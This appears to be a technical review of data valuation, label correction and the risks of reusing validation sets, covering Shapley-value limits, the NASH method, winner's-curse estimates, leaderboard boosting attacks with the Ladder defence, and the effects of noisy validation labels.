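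Even small shifts in the validation inputs can change how much credit each training example gets. According to Shen and colleagues, Shapley values shrink under feature noise because the noise changes which training examples are nearest to each validation example. Near the boundary between two classes, positive and negative contributions tend to cancel out. Farther from the boundary, fewer training examples get positive values.

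Average validation accuracy can be a good enough guide when the validation set covers the groups well. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* describes a method that weights training examples by comparing them with a reference set. The method still worked well for the worst-performing group of bird photographs when guided only by average validation accuracy, without group information. The paper suggests this was because the validation set covered the groups fairly evenly.

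Without such coverage, one can give each group equal weight or optimise accuracy on the group where it is lowest. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (2024) estimates which training examples most reduce accuracy on that group and removes them. On a set of face photographs, this improved the group's accuracy more than balancing the data did, and removed 2.4 times fewer examples. However, the examples it removes don't necessarily have wrong labels.

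These scores are also noisier. If 20 infants count for as much as 980 adults, the standard error of the combined score is about 4.5 percentage points, compared with 0.95 for ordinary accuracy. Giving a small subgroup more weight increases its influence on the search but adds no information about it.

### Equal values, different datasets

Data values are meant to show what each training example contributes, but a Shapley value is also an average, taken over the example's effect on validation accuracy in all the subsets it could join. The example gets a single number even if it raises accuracy for infants and lowers it for adults.

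Wang and colleagues give an example in which this loses important information. Three clients, such as hospitals, each have some training data. The validation set comes in equal parts from three sources, A, B and C, and a classifier labels examples from a source correctly if it has trained on data from that source.

In the first case, each client has data from a different source. In the second case, clients 1 and 2 both have data from A and B, and client 3 has data from C. The scores are:

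| Clients whose data are used | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

In the first case, every client always adds 1/3, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. In the second case, client 3 also always adds 1/3. Whichever of clients 1 and 2 comes first adds 2/3 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 1/3. All three clients have the same value in both cases.

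But suppose we can choose only two clients. In the first case, any pair is equally good. In the second, the best pairs include client 3, because clients 1 and 2 duplicate each other. We couldn't tell this from the values alone.

The example illustrates a general result. With n training examples there are 2^n − 1 non-empty subsets, each with its own score, and the Shapley formula reduces these scores to n values. Wang and colleagues prove that for any list of values and any two different subsets $S_1$ and $S_2$ (neither empty nor containing all n examples), at least two sets of scores produce exactly those values. $S_1$ is at least as good as $S_2$ under one set of scores and worse under the other.

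Consider any rule that compares the two datasets using only the Shapley values. Let $p_1$ be the lowest probability that it answers correctly when $S_1$ is at least as good, taken over all possible sets of scores, and let $p_2$ be the lowest probability when $S_2$ is better. Then

$$p_1 + p_2 \le 1$$

A coin toss already achieves ½ + ½ = 1, so no such rule has a better guarantee than guessing. Leave-one-out values have the same limitation.

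The proof works by changing the scores without changing any Shapley value. In the example, the two cases differ by 1/3 for each set that contains exactly one of clients 1 and 2. Suppose a score gave one point to each of those sets and none to any other. Whichever of the two clients came first would add the point and the other would remove it, so both would average zero. We can therefore add any multiple of this score to another score without changing the Shapley values, and a large enough multiple reverses the comparison between the two datasets.

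This is a worst-case result, and its proof allows scores of any size, including ones that no classifier could produce. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, similarly point out that scores from real training aren't arbitrary and that Shapley values do work well on some tasks. So the theorem shows that anyone who relies on Shapley values has to assume something about the scores, not that the values usually fail. The example of the three clients is more worrying in practice, because duplicated data and missing sources are common.

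### When the values do rank wrong labels correctly

Wang and colleagues also prove a positive result. Suppose that for every badly labelled example i, every clean example j, and every set S that contains neither,

$$V(S \cup \{i\}) \le V(S \cup \{j\})$$

where V is validation accuracy. Then, as mentioned earlier, no bad example can have a higher Shapley value than a clean one. The set of all the clean examples also scores at least as high as any other set of the same size, because one can turn any such set into it by swapping bad examples for clean ones, and no swap lowers the score. Ties are still possible, and the ranking doesn't show where the bad examples end and the clean ones begin.

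Random label flips in otherwise similar data seem to come close to this condition. Wang and colleagues took 200 training examples from each of several datasets, flipped some of the labels at random, and trained on the examples with the highest Shapley values. They compared the results with those from 50,000 random selections of the same size. With no flipped labels, Shapley selection was slightly better than the average random selection, and sometimes worse. When they flipped many labels, it came close to or beat the best of the 50,000.

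But the condition has to hold for every set S, and correct labels can break it. If the training set contains the eight animals from the previous section except A and D, all correctly labeled, and the validation set includes the two small dogs, the classifier gets five of the six validation animals right. Adding D with its correct label, "cat", reduces this to four, because both small dogs are closest to D. Adding A instead, with the wrong label "dog", leaves it at five, so the mislabeled example gives a higher score than the correctly labeled one.

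A large but normal infant heart, correctly labelled "normal", may cause the classifier to miss some enlarged hearts in adults. If adults make up 98% of the validation set, these errors can outweigh the benefit to infants and give the correct label a negative value. A mislabelled adult whose neighbours outvote it has a value close to zero, so someone who inspects the lowest values first would check the infant's correct label before the adult's wrong one.

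A wrong label can even help. If a training set contains no wolves, adding a husky mislabelled "wolf" may help the classifier recognise some wolves, while adding another correctly labelled cat makes little difference.

A few exceptions don't necessarily ruin the ranking, because each value is an average over many sets. The condition is most likely to fail when errors depend on the features. People tend to mislabel ambiguous examples, which often lie where the classes overlap, so a wrong label may agree with most of the validation examples nearby. If the validation set lacks a subgroup, the condition can hold but do little to separate that subgroup's clean and mislabelled examples, because their values may all be near zero. If the validation labels follow a different convention from the training labels, the ranking can be completely reversed, as in *CAVA*.

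Values can also mislead when people use them to remove data. *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards* (2025) removed examples with high or low values and tracked the representation of groups by sex and age. The effect depended on the valuation method and on how missing entries had been filled in, so a group could shrink because of a technical choice unrelated to its labels.

Wang and colleagues describe another kind of score for which Shapley values work perfectly. Give each training example a fixed weight $w_i$, and suppose that

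$$V(S) = f\Big(w_0 + \sum_{i \in S} w_i\Big)$$

for some function f that never decreases. The best set of any size then consists of the examples with the highest Shapley values. In tests on many noisy versions of each dataset, Shapley selection tended to work better when a function of this form closely matched the real scores.

Some classifiers have exactly this form if the validation set has a single example. Suppose each training example votes for its own label, with more weight if it is similar to the validation example. Then $w_i$ is the strength of the vote, positive if the label is right for the validation example and negative if it isn't. The prediction is correct when the total is positive. But a second validation example would need different weights, and the average of the two scores generally doesn't have this form.

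### One value for each validation example

Tian and colleagues' method, NASH, uses this difference between a single validation example and a whole validation set. They argue that overall validation accuracy mixes several "roles" of data. One training example may help with infants and another with adults, and the two can have the same Shapley value even though they aren't interchangeable. Adding up values also doesn't account for the examples already selected. If the classifier already recognises every adult, more X-rays of adults won't raise its accuracy, but they may still have high values.

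NASH therefore gives each training example a separate value for each validation example:

1. Train classifiers on many subsets of the data, as for ordinary Shapley values, and record which validation examples each classifier gets right.
2. For each validation example v, calculate the Shapley value $\phi_i(v)$ of each training example i, using a score of 1 if the prediction for v is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
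3. For a possible selection M, add up the values for each validation example separately, which gives a total $T_v(M) = \sum_{i \in M} \phi_i(v)$.
4. Starting from an empty selection, repeatedly add the training example that most increases

$$\sum_{v} \left(1 - e^{-\lambda\, T_v(M)}\right)$$

The number λ controls how quickly the exponential curve flattens. It flattens because once a prediction is correct, raising the total $T_v(M)$ further can't make it more correct. Tian and colleagues show that, under an assumption described below, the classifier will probably get v right once $T_v(M)$ passes some threshold. They don't know the threshold for each example, so they use the curve in place of the probability that the total has passed it. The same increase in the total therefore counts for more when the total is low.

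Without the curve, splitting up each example's Shapley value would achieve nothing. The separate values average to the ordinary one, so adding them up would give the original ranking.

We can see the effect in the second case with the three clients, treating each source as if it were one validation example. Clients 1 and 2 each have a value of ½ for A, ½ for B and 0 for C. Client 3 has a value of 1 for C and 0 for the others. With λ = 2, the two kinds of pair compare like this:

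| Pair | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C | Plain sum | Sum with the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.73 |
| 1 and 3 | ½ | ½ | 1 | 2 | 2.13 |

The plain sums are equal, but the curve favours the pair that covers all three sources.

The threshold relies on the assumption that a training example is consistently good or consistently bad for a given validation example. Whatever else is in the training set, adding the training example either never turns a correct prediction into a wrong one or never turns a wrong prediction into a correct one. Tian and colleagues tested this on the Wind dataset, with 10,000 samples for each training-validation pair. The assumption failed in 0.025% of samples for the median training example and 0.16% for the worst one. These rates would be low in any case, because one example rarely changes a prediction. But with 200 training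 examples, the average net effect of one on a validation example that ends up correct is only 1/200, or 0.5%, so violations seem fairly rare even compared with that effect.

NASH takes little more computation than ordinary Shapley values, because calculating the classifiers' accuracy already produces their separate predictions. Selecting 10,000 of 20,000 training examples with 5,000 validation examples took about 53 seconds once the values were known. If no value is negative, adding one example at a time is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the highest possible sum. Real data contain negative values, so the guarantee doesn't apply, but this procedure still reached much higher sums than any of 100,000 random selections.

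In their main tests, Tian and colleagues selected different shares of the training data for six classification tasks. Three used simple classifiers on tables of numbers, and three used the language models BERT and Llama 2 on sentences. NASH gave higher accuracy than random selection and ordinary Shapley selection at every size they tested. In further tests it usually did better, including on tasks with numerical targets. A version without the curve did worse than every version with one.

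Tian and colleagues present these gains in graphs, without a table of the differences. The graphs show validation accuracy, which the method is designed to raise, so part of the gain may come from fitting the particular validation examples. NASH can fit these examples more closely than ordinary Shapley selection can, because it uses separate information about each one.

### Does better selection find more wrong labels?

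Tian and colleagues also flipped up to 30% of the training labels. As the noise increased, ordinary Shapley selection improved relative to random selection, but NASH still outperformed it. They measured the accuracy of the resulting classifiers, not how many flipped labels each method excluded. The experiment therefore shows that NASH selects training data better under label noise, but not whether it detects wrong labels better.

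There are reasons to doubt that it would. NASH leaves out correctly labelled examples if they duplicate ones it has already chosen, so being left out is weak evidence of a wrong label. It also bases its values on whether predictions are right or wrong. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* found that such values missed more wrong labels than values based on probabilities.

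Tian and colleagues suggest that NASH can identify corrupted examples because they are likely to harm performance on every validation example. This seems too strong. A dog mislabelled "cat" makes it harder for the model to recognise similar dogs, but it may help the model recognise some cats.

Still, the separate values could help find errors. Suppose a correctly labelled infant adds 0.02 to the expected number of correct predictions for infants and subtracts 0.02 for adults, while a mislabelled adult subtracts 0.02 for similar adults and adds 0.02 for less similar ones. Both have an overall value of zero. Looking only at the most similar validation examples would separate them, because the infant's label helps there and the adult's label hurts. Tian and colleagues didn't test this, and it would work only if the validation set contained similar examples with correct labels.

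*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) offers more direct evidence that information about subgroups can help. Its method uses a held-out set with known groups to weight training examples so as to improve performance on the worst group. When the training data contained wrong labels, the method gave most correctly labelled minority examples higher weights than majority examples, and gave almost all mislabelled minority examples weights close to zero. It therefore separated rare examples from wrong ones, which an overall average often fails to do, but it needed both group information and carefully checked labels for the held-out set.

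## What happens when a search reuses one validation set many times?

A label search may score thousands of candidates on the same validation examples. The highest of these noisy scores is too high on average, even if the candidates are unrelated. A search that uses earlier scores to choose its next candidates, a practice known as adaptive reuse, can also gradually fit the validation examples.

### The best of many noisy scores

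Suppose that 16 classifiers are all truly 90% accurate, and we score each on a different set of 1,000 examples. The standard error is 0.95 points, so the scores scatter around 90%. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will score about 91.7%. The best of 1,000 such classifiers will score about 93.1%. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. For a large number K of candidates with standard error σ, it grows roughly as

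$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln K}$$

which is slow, but has no upper limit until the score reaches 100%.

The winner's curse is milder in a label search because the candidates share one validation set, so much of the sampling error cancels out, as in the paired comparison earlier. In *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026) tested eight configurations of a language model with 64 exam questions, either dividing the questions among the configurations or giving all 64 to each. The winner's score exceeded the best true accuracy by an average of 18.9 points when each configuration answered its own eight questions, and by 3.1 points when all eight configurations answered the same 64.

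Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, measured the effect in their own program, which searches for the best model for a table of data. The program had seemed to beat two established competitors, partly because it picked its model by test score. They recorded every candidate's test score and found that picking the candidate with the highest score inflated accuracy by at most 0.27 points, about a fifth of what the formula above predicts.

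Seed noise differs from one training run to the next, so it doesn't cancel in this way. If seed noise is 0.47 points, as estimated earlier for 1,000 images, the best of 1,000 training runs on the same labels would score about 1.5 points above the average run.

A search that keeps every change that scores higher will also keep some harmful changes. Suppose a change truly lowers accuracy by 0.5 points, and the noise in the comparison has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The search will accept the change 16% of the time, and when it does, accuracy will seem to have risen by about a quarter of a point on average.

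Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied such a loop with language models that rewrite their own instructions for a task. In each round, the model proposed four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of questions, which stayed the same throughout. With 16 questions, the final score on that set was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 separate questions. With 256 questions, it was 1 to 5 points higher. In one case, on a task that involved sorting bank customers' queries, the score on the 16 questions rose by 12.5 points while accuracy on the separate questions fell by 0.6, too little to distinguish from no change. Hu and Tang also tried several stricter rules for accepting a new version, but over whole runs none did better than keeping whichever version scored higher.

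### Learning the validation labels from scores alone

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how far adaptive reuse can go. They consider a machine learning competition in which entrants submit predicted labels for a set of examples, and a public leaderboard shows how many they got right. Their "boosting attack" reaches a high score without looking at a single example. With two classes, 0 and 1, it goes like this:

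1. Submit k random lists of 0s and 1s.
2. Note the score of each list.
3. Keep the lists that got at least half the labels right.
4. For each example, answer with the majority vote of the lists you kept.

Suppose there are 1,000 hidden labels. A random list gets 500 of them right on average, with a standard deviation of 16. The lists that get more than half right average about 513 correct answers, so each of their answers has about a 51.3% chance of being correct. One such list is barely better than guessing, but different lists make unrelated errors, so a majority vote among many of them is right more often than any single one.

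Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, uses a version that wastes no submissions. If a list scores below half, swapping all its 0s and 1s turns it into one that scores above half. With n hidden labels, the majority vote then gets a share of about

$$\Phi\left(0.8\sqrt{k/n}\right)$$

right, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 1,000 hidden labels this gives:

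| Lists submitted | Score of the majority vote | Score of the best single list |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 52% |
| 100 | 60% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 79% | 55% |

Zheng simulated the attack on 1,000 examples, and the score climbed to about 80% within 1,000 submissions, as the formula predicts.

The true accuracy is still 50%. Blum and Hardt ran the attack on 12,000 random labels, and the leaderboard used 4,000 of them. The final list scored far above chance on those 4,000 and close to chance on the other 8,000.

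The last two columns of the table grow at different rates. Picking the best of k lists written in advance gains an amount proportional to √(ln k / n), while combining the lists according to their scores at first gains an amount proportional to √(k/n). Doubling the number of scores therefore requires doubling the number of validation examples to keep the error from combining lists constant.

When a label search uses a genetic algorithm, crossover unintentionally does something similar to this attack by combining candidates that scored well partly by luck. James and Collomosse's search scored about 10,000 candidates on about 1,700 pictures. By luck alone, it could not have come close to the 97% of 1,700 hidden labels that the formula gives for 10,000 random lists, because it can affect the validation predictions only through the choice of training pictures, and a linear classifier can't produce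 every possible list of predictions.

In a simpler attack, the attacker changes one answer at a time and keeps each change that raises the score, which reveals all n hidden labels after n + 1 submissions. Zheng shows that a variant with two accounts works even if the competition displays only exact ranks. Label correction follows the same procedure when a search changes one training label at a time and retrains a one-nearest-neighbour classifier. The search ends up with the labels that score highest on the validation set, whether or not they are true, as with animal D earlier.

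### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits what the leaderboard reveals. If a new score beats the previous best by more than a fixed step, the Ladder displays it, rounded to a multiple of that step. Otherwise it displays the previous best again. With a step of one percentage point, the displayed score can change at most about 100 times, however many lists an entrant submits, so most submissions in a boosting attack reveal almost nothing.

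They prove that with a suitable step, the displayed score is within an amount of order

$$\left(\frac{\ln(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

of the best true score so far. The number of submissions k now appears only inside a logarithm. They also prove that no method can get the error below the order of √(ln k / n).

The right step size is hard to choose in advance, so a second version requires an improvement of more than one standard error, calculated from the examples on which the old and new predictions differ. In a simulated attack on 4,000 labels, this version kept the bias small. Applying it to 1,785 real submissions from a competition on the website Kaggle hardly changed the ranking, though that competition had shown little overfitting to begin with.

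Zheng found a way around the second version of the Ladder. The attacker starts with a list that is half 0s and half 1s, then swaps one 0 with one 1 in each submission. If a swap corrects two answers, the score rises by 2/n, which exceeds the standard error of √2/n, so the Ladder displays the improvement. Correcting a single answer would raise the score by exactly one standard error, which isn't enough.

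The version with a fixed step is safer but needs a lot of data. Zheng estimates that a precision of 10 points takes about 1,000 validation examples, and a precision of one point takes about a million. A Ladder with a step of 10 points would protect the validation set, but it would also hide the 2-point gain from correcting all 500 wrong labels in the earlier example.

### Counting what a search can choose

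The Ladder works because it leaves few possible outcomes, and this idea leads to a general bound. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, state it in terms of descriptions. Suppose a search must end with one of N classifiers, and the list of N doesn't depend on the validation set. Then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, every classifier on the list has a validation accuracy within

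$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true accuracy, where n is the number of validation examples. The bound covers all N classifiers at once, so it holds however the search arrives at its choice. If it takes b bits to specify one of the classifiers, then N is 2^b, and the margin grows roughly as √(b/n).

The result of James and Collomosse's genetic algorithm is a string of about 25,000 bits, one per training picture. With 1,700 validation examples and 95% confidence, the bound gives these margins:

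| What the search can choose | Bits | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, one fixed rule | 0 | 3.3 |
| One of 1,024 fixed rules | 10 | 5.6 |
| Any 3 of 25,000 pictures to drop | 41 | 9.7 |
| Any 100 of 25,000 pictures to drop | 936 | 44 |
| Any selection of the 25,000 pictures | 25,000 | 226 |

Choosing among 1,024 rules widens the margin surprisingly little compared with having only one. Letting the searcher choose three pictures to drop widens it more, because it takes many bits to specify which three. At about 4,900 bits the margin passes 100 points, the most that two accuracies can differ, so beyond this the bound rules nothing out.

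We could try to tighten the bound by describing the search instead of its result. The random starting candidates and mutations don't depend on the validation set, so we don't need to describe them. If the scores decided only which ten of the 50 candidates survived each generation, describing those choices would take about 33 bits per generation, or 8,300 bits over 250 generations. That is a third of the original figure, but the bound is still vacuous.

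An empty bound allows for overfitting but doesn't show that it happened. The bound has to hold for every possible search, including one that works like the boosting attack, and the genetic algorithm may have found selections that do just as well on new pictures. Finding out requires scoring those selections on examples the search didn't use.

### Short prompts and one-bit feedback

Researchers have reused some benchmarks for years, and new test sets usually confirm most of the progress. Bertran and colleagues suggest that this is because successful methods have short descriptions. They tested the idea with AI agents, which are useful here because a new agent can start with no memory of what an earlier one learned.

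An "explorer" agent developed a model, seeing only its validation score after each attempt. Another agent summarised the winning approach in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A third agent, the "reproducer", received this summary and the training data but could not access the validation set or the explorer's code. The eight datasets covered tables, images, text, image generation and human preferences.

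The explorers' models improved 41 times, and in 38 of these cases the reproducers came within 5% of the explorer's validation result or beat it. Reproducers without a summary did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the summaries contained the information that mattered. A typical summary named a kind of network, its size and a few training settings. The explorers' models also performed about as well on held-out data as on the validation set.

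Bertran and colleagues then used a variant of the Ladder to replace the explorer's validation score with a single bit, "improved" or "not improved". The explorers did as well as before or slightly better on all eight datasets. On the five classification datasets, validation and held-out accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points.

Finally, they tried to make the agents overfit. They told the explorers to maximise validation performance by any means and let them read the validation examples, which the explorers used for training. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one. A 128-token summary was enough to reproduce 58 of the other 64 results, but none of these 38.

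This is good evidence that ordinary model development can be described briefly and overfits little. The formal guarantee for the summaries is much weaker evidence than the held-out results, because its margin for a 32-token summary is about 20 points with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples. The overfitted explorers also trained directly on validation examples, which is much cruder than fitting those examples gradually through scores.

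### Why a list of label changes is different

A few tokens can describe a network because the reader already knows what the words mean, but an arbitrary list of label changes has no such shorthand. Specifying which 500 of 25,000 examples to change takes about 3,500 bits, and more if the list must also give each one a new class.

A list of true corrections can be described briefly as "label every photograph correctly", because anyone who can recognise the animals can work out the changes from the photographs. But a search guided by validation accuracy can't follow that instruction. If it made changes because they happened to suit the validation examples, nobody could reconstruct those changes without the examples. By contrast, "drop every picture from the image search" is short, and anyone can apply it.

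Bertran and colleagues think one-bit feedback was enough because their agents were choosing between very different approaches, with effects large enough to show up as "improved" or "not improved". Correcting a single label usually has far too small an effect to be detected this way, as the earlier estimates showed.

One-bit feedback gives only a weak guarantee here too. Bertran and colleagues allowed 50 attempts and seven improvements, which gives a margin of at most 4.7 points with 5,000 validation examples. For a label search with 10,000 attempts, 20 accepted changes and 1,700 validation examples, the same formula gives a margin of about 20 points.

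*Scalable Nested Optimization for Deep Learning* (2024) gives direct evidence that a search over very many settings can overfit a validation set. Its experiment used 50 training and 50 validation images from CIFAR-10. Each parameter of a large network had its own setting for how strongly training pulled it towards zero, more than 50 million settings in total. Tuning them on the validation images gave 100% validation accuracy but much lower test accuracy.

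Reweighting training examples is very similar to correcting labels, and it can overfit the validation set. *On Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Optimization Problem* (2022) reports an experiment tuning one weight for each of 2,000 training images, using 1,000 validation images. Test loss rose when the optimisation ran for more steps. *Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021) also found overfitting to the validation data in experiments with gradient-based tuning, which included reweighting images with noisy labels.

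### Noise or overfitting?

Some recent work suggests that people blame overfitting too quickly when a long search goes wrong. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that enters past Kaggle competitions by writing programs that train models and improving those programs through evolutionary search. Similar earlier agents had done worse on test data when they ran for longer, and their developers had blamed overfitting.

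AIRA2 splits the labelled data once, at the start. The agent trains on 80% of the examples, scores on another 10% guide the search, and the last 10% is used only to pick the final program. A separate process calculates all the scores, and the agent never gets the labels of either 10%. The competition's test set is not used until the end.

To see how much this mattered, Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran a version in which the agent chose its own validation splits and reported its own scores. These are the average positions on the leaderboards of 30 competitions, on a scale where 100 is first place:

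| | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, hidden evaluation | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Agent evaluates itself | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

The standard errors are about 4 points, so the gap is well beyond what chance would explain. Results kept improving for three days with the fixed evaluation, but stalled after the first day without it.

This comparison alone can't separate overfitting from noise, because the fixed evaluation removes several problems at once, including lucky splits and bugs in the agent's scoring code, one of which had produced perfect scores. In a more informative check, Hambardzumyan and colleagues picked the final program by its score on the examples that had guided the search, instead of on the untouched 10%, and the test results were almost the same. If the search had badly overfitted those examples, this should have led to worse choices. They conclude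 that the earlier decline came from noisy evaluation, though they add that overfitting may still become a problem as agents get more computing power.

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) found a modest gap between validation and test results. Six research agents worked on 18 machine learning tasks, with three runs per task and 100 attempts per run. The agents saw only validation results, and at the end of each run the program with the best validation result was tested once. On a scale where 1 is usually the distance between the worst and best possible results, the agents' average test improvements were between 0.13 and 0.19. The average gap between validation and test improvement was between 0.025 and 0.045, or 13% to 30% of the test improvement, depending on the agent.

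The gap includes differences in both directions, so part of it is ordinary sampling error. It also did not correlate significantly with how much a run improved on the test set. An agent that kept every change that raised the validation score improved by 0.192 on average, compared with 0.193 for the best of the six.

These results are reassuring about searches over programs, but they don't carry over easily to searches over individual labels. Zou and colleagues allowed only 100 attempts per run, and a program that trains a good model usually has a short description. A label search can make thousands of attempts and choose every label separately, so it is more like the reweighting experiments, which did show overfitting.

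AIRA2's data split would still help, because it reveals overfitting. But trusted labels are scarce. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last versions of the instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, but a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. Someone with 1,000 trusted examples might use 750 for the search and set aside 250. On those 250, the 2-point gain from the earlier example would have a standard error of 1.3 points.

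## What if the validation labels contain errors too?

The estimates so far assumed that every validation label is correct. But the people who label the training set often label the validation set too, and make the same kinds of mistakes in both. Random errors in the validation labels do fairly little harm. If the validation errors follow the same pattern as the training errors, however, a model trained on the correct labels can have lower validation accuracy than one trained on the wrong labels.

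### Random errors

The earlier two-class formula for random errors extends to any number of classes. Suppose there are K classes, each validation label is wrong with probability e, and all the wrong classes are equally likely. The prediction of a classifier with true accuracy A can match the label in two ways. Both can be correct, which has probability A(1 − e), or both can be wrong and name the same class, which has probability (1 − A)e/(K − 1). The expected measured accuracy is therefore

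$$A(1-e) + (1-A)\frac{e}{K-1} = \frac{e}{K-1} + A\left(1 - \frac{eK}{K-1}\right)$$

The better of two classifiers still has the higher expected score if the last bracket is positive, which requires e to be below (K − 1)/K. That limit is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. At the limit, the labels contain no information about the true classes.

The difference between two classifiers' measured accuracies is their true difference multiplied by the bracket. With ten classes and 20% wrong labels, the bracket is 0.78, so classifiers with true accuracies of 90% and 92% score about 72.2% and 73.8%, a gap of 1.6 points instead of 2.

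A smaller gap takes more validation examples to detect. If each classifier had its own validation set, the comparison would need about four times as many, because scores near 73% also vary more than scores near 91%. A paired comparison suffers much less. With 20% random errors and ten classes, about 82% of the examples that only one classifier gets right still affect the result. The number of examples needed grows by a factor of 0.822/0.778² ≈ 1.36. With two classes the cost is higher, because every wrong label gives the point to the wrong classifier:

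| Wrong validation labels | Gap remaining, ten classes | Examples needed | Gap remaining, two classes | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94% | 1.07× | 90% | 1.2× |
| 10% | 89% | 1.15× | 80% | 1.6× |
| 20% | 78% | 1.36× | 60% | 2.8× |
| 40% | 56% | 2.1× | 20% | 25× |

These figures ignore the few examples that both classifiers get wrong in different ways.

### Errors that depend on the class

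Real errors are rarely spread so evenly. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, prove that accuracy can still identify the best classifier under three conditions:

- The probability of each wrong label depends only on the true class, not on the individual example.
- In every class, the correct label is more common than any single wrong one. It doesn't have to be the majority.
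- One of the available classifiers gets every example right.

Under these conditions, the perfect classifier has the highest expected accuracy on the noisy labels. As another classifier's accuracy on those labels approaches this maximum, its true accuracy approaches 100%.

The proof works out what each mistake costs. Let $T_{ij}$ be the probability that an example of class i has the label j, let $\pi_i$ be the share of examples in class i, and let $C_{ij}$ be the share of class i that the classifier assigns to class j. The classifier's expected score is below that of the perfect classifier by

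$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j \neq i} \pi_i\, C_{ij}\,(T_{ii} - T_{ij})$$

Mistaking class i for class j therefore reduces the expected number of predictions scored as correct by $T_{ii} - T_{ij}$. The second condition makes this difference positive for every such mistake, so any mistake lowers the expected score. When label errors are random, every mistake lowers it by the same amount, so the ranking of all classifiers does not change.

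With class-dependent errors, some mistakes lower the score less than others, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that imperfect classifiers are ranked correctly. Suppose a validation set contains 400 cats, 300 huskies and 300 wolves, and the labellers call a random 30% of the huskies "wolf" but make no other errors. A perfect classifier scores 91%. Mistaking a husky for a wolf lowers the expected number of predictions that match the labels by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while mistaking it for a cat lowers it by 0.7. A classifier whose only mistakes are calling 40 huskies wolves will score 89.4% on average, and one whose only mistakes are calling 25 huskies cats will score 89.25%. The classifier with more mistakes scores slightly higher. This matters more for a label search than the guarantee for the perfect classifier, because the search always compares imperfect ones.

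The other conditions can fail too. If the labellers called 60% of the huskies "wolf", a classifier that called every husky a wolf would score 88% and a perfect one only 82%. If the classes overlap, so that no classifier can be perfect, the most common noisy label can be the wrong one, as in the earlier example where 55% of the animals in a region were dogs but most of the labels there were "cat".

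Chen and colleagues also calculate how far sampling error can mislead. For one classifier and 1,000 noisy validation examples, there is a 99% chance that its expected noisy accuracy is at most 4.8 points below the measured one. To bound true accuracy, we divide this margin by the smallest amount by which a mistake lowers the chance of matching the noisy label. That amount is 0.4 in the husky example, so the margin grows to 12 points. It grows further when a search picks the best of thousands of scores.

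Noisy validation labels work well for choices that have a larger effect than changing a single label. Chen and colleagues used them to decide which stage of training to keep. On CIFAR-10 with 40% random noise, the network got 74.2% of the test images right at the end of training, and 90.1% at the stage that scored best on 5,000 noisy validation images. On the million clothing photographs with real label errors, choosing the stage with 14,000 noisy labels gave 69.1%, and with 14,000 clean ones 69.0%.

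### Correcting labels with a noisy validation set

*Set a Thief to Catch a Thief* applies the same theorem to label correction. Its method needs no trusted labels at all:

1. Train an encoder, a network that turns each image into a list of numbers, without using any labels.
2. Split the noisy training set at random into two halves, one for training and one for validation.
3. Fit a linear model to the training half and use it to predict the labels of the validation half.
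4. Change the labels of the training half slightly, in the direction that reduces the prediction error. A linear model has an exact solution, so this step needs no repeated training.
5. Put the changed labels back, split the data again, and repeat until the labels hardly change.
6. Pick out the examples whose labels agree with those of similar images, use them to improve the encoder, and return to step 2.

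The repeated splitting gives almost every label a turn in the training half, where the method can correct it.

On CIFAR-10, with 80% of the labels replaced by arbitrary ones, the method ended up with 96.9% of the labels correct and a test accuracy of 95.2%. The original meta label correction, which uses clean validation images, ended up with only 38.6% of the labels correct. With 90% of the labels replaced, the new method's test accuracy was still 95.0%. Presumably about a tenth of the replacement labels were correct by chance, so about 81% of all labels were wrong, which is still below the 90% limit for ten classes. When 40% of the labels were switched to similar classes, the method ended up with 97.9% of the labels correct.

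The noisy validation set accounts for only part of this result. Without the label correction steps, the encoder and the selected examples still gave a test accuracy of 92.1% at 80% noise. A more direct test kept the encoder fixed and changed only the validation set. The noisy half, about 25,000 images, worked about as well as 1,500 to 3,000 clean images, and better than the 1,000 clean ones that such methods normally use.

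A random noisy validation set also worked better than sets of examples that seemed to be correctly labelled. At 80% noise, the random set led to 92.6% correct labels, compared with 74.4% for choosing the examples with the lowest training loss and 84.3% for choosing confident members of clusters. These two rules probably did worse because they favour some kinds of image over others, while a random half covers everything in the training set, and poor coverage did more damage here than wrong labels.

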